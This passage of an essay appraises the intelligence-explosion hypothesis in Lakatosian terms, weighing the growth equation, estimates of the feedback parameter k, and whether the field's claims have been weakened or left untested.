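The theory has become much more specific since the exchange on Häggström's blog. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper described three possible stories about k but had no measurements of AI research to choose between them. Researchers now have an equation, a threshold for r and rough estimates of both r and k. They responded to the objection about the shortage of research compute by adding compute to the equation, which is a fair example of a good revision. That gave Whitfill and Wu something new to test in companies' budgets, but their results conflict, so the revision is not yet a success.

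AI systems now do part of AI research, so one of the hypothesis's premises has also begun to come true. Many sceptics in 2013 would not have expected this so soon. But Good's argument doesn't imply a date for machines that can design machines, so most of the credit belongs to people who expected capable AI, whether or not they expected an explosion.

The case against the field starts with how its supporters have weakened their claims. After Good's predicted dates passed, supporters of his argument dropped them. Many also now predict a burst that fits years of progress into months, rather than machines that leave human intelligence far behind. Lakatos distrusted revisions that reduce a theory's content, and the newer claim is easier to satisfy. But it also comes with a threshold, which Good's version lacked. If measured values of k stayed well below 1, that would count against the newer claim.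 It is hard to say what measurement in 1965 would have counted against Good's.

Some of the estimates are also too easy to adjust. Eth and Davidson's corrections to r, for example, were as large as the estimates. Lakatos complained about similar patched-up theorising in the social psychology of his day, where researchers used statistics to produce small successes without a unifying idea. The growth equation does unify the work on intelligence explosions, but corrections that large allow almost any answer.

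Most importantly, nobody has yet confirmed the hypothesis's distinctive prediction, that each speed-up in research produces further ones. The closest evidence is METR's estimate of a single doubling in pace at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate k at about 0.6, but this is too uncertain to establish which side of the threshold the loop is on.

In Lakatos's terms, the field has made theoretical progress since 2013 but hardly any empirical progress on its central claim. He was willing to call a programme at that stage scientific, but not successful. Of the four histories, the field's most resembles that of exobiology, where researchers have confirmed several premises but not the decisive one. It doesn't yet resemble that of parapsychology, because researchers haven't spent decades looking for a self-improvement loop without finding one.

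However, the field's youth is a weaker excuse than it was. In 2013 nobody could have collected the data that Sumpter wanted. Today the most useful records exist, but a few companies hold them, so outsiders lack evidence more because of secrecy than because the field is young. Each year also becomes a fairer test as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose AI systems were doing most of the work at several companies in 2029, and the records showed k stuck at 0.6. Supporters might answer that the loop only starts once AI does all of the work. That could be true, since a few tasks that only people can do may hold everything else back. But supporters would then need to make a new prediction, such as which tasks those are and how much k should rise when AI learns to do them.
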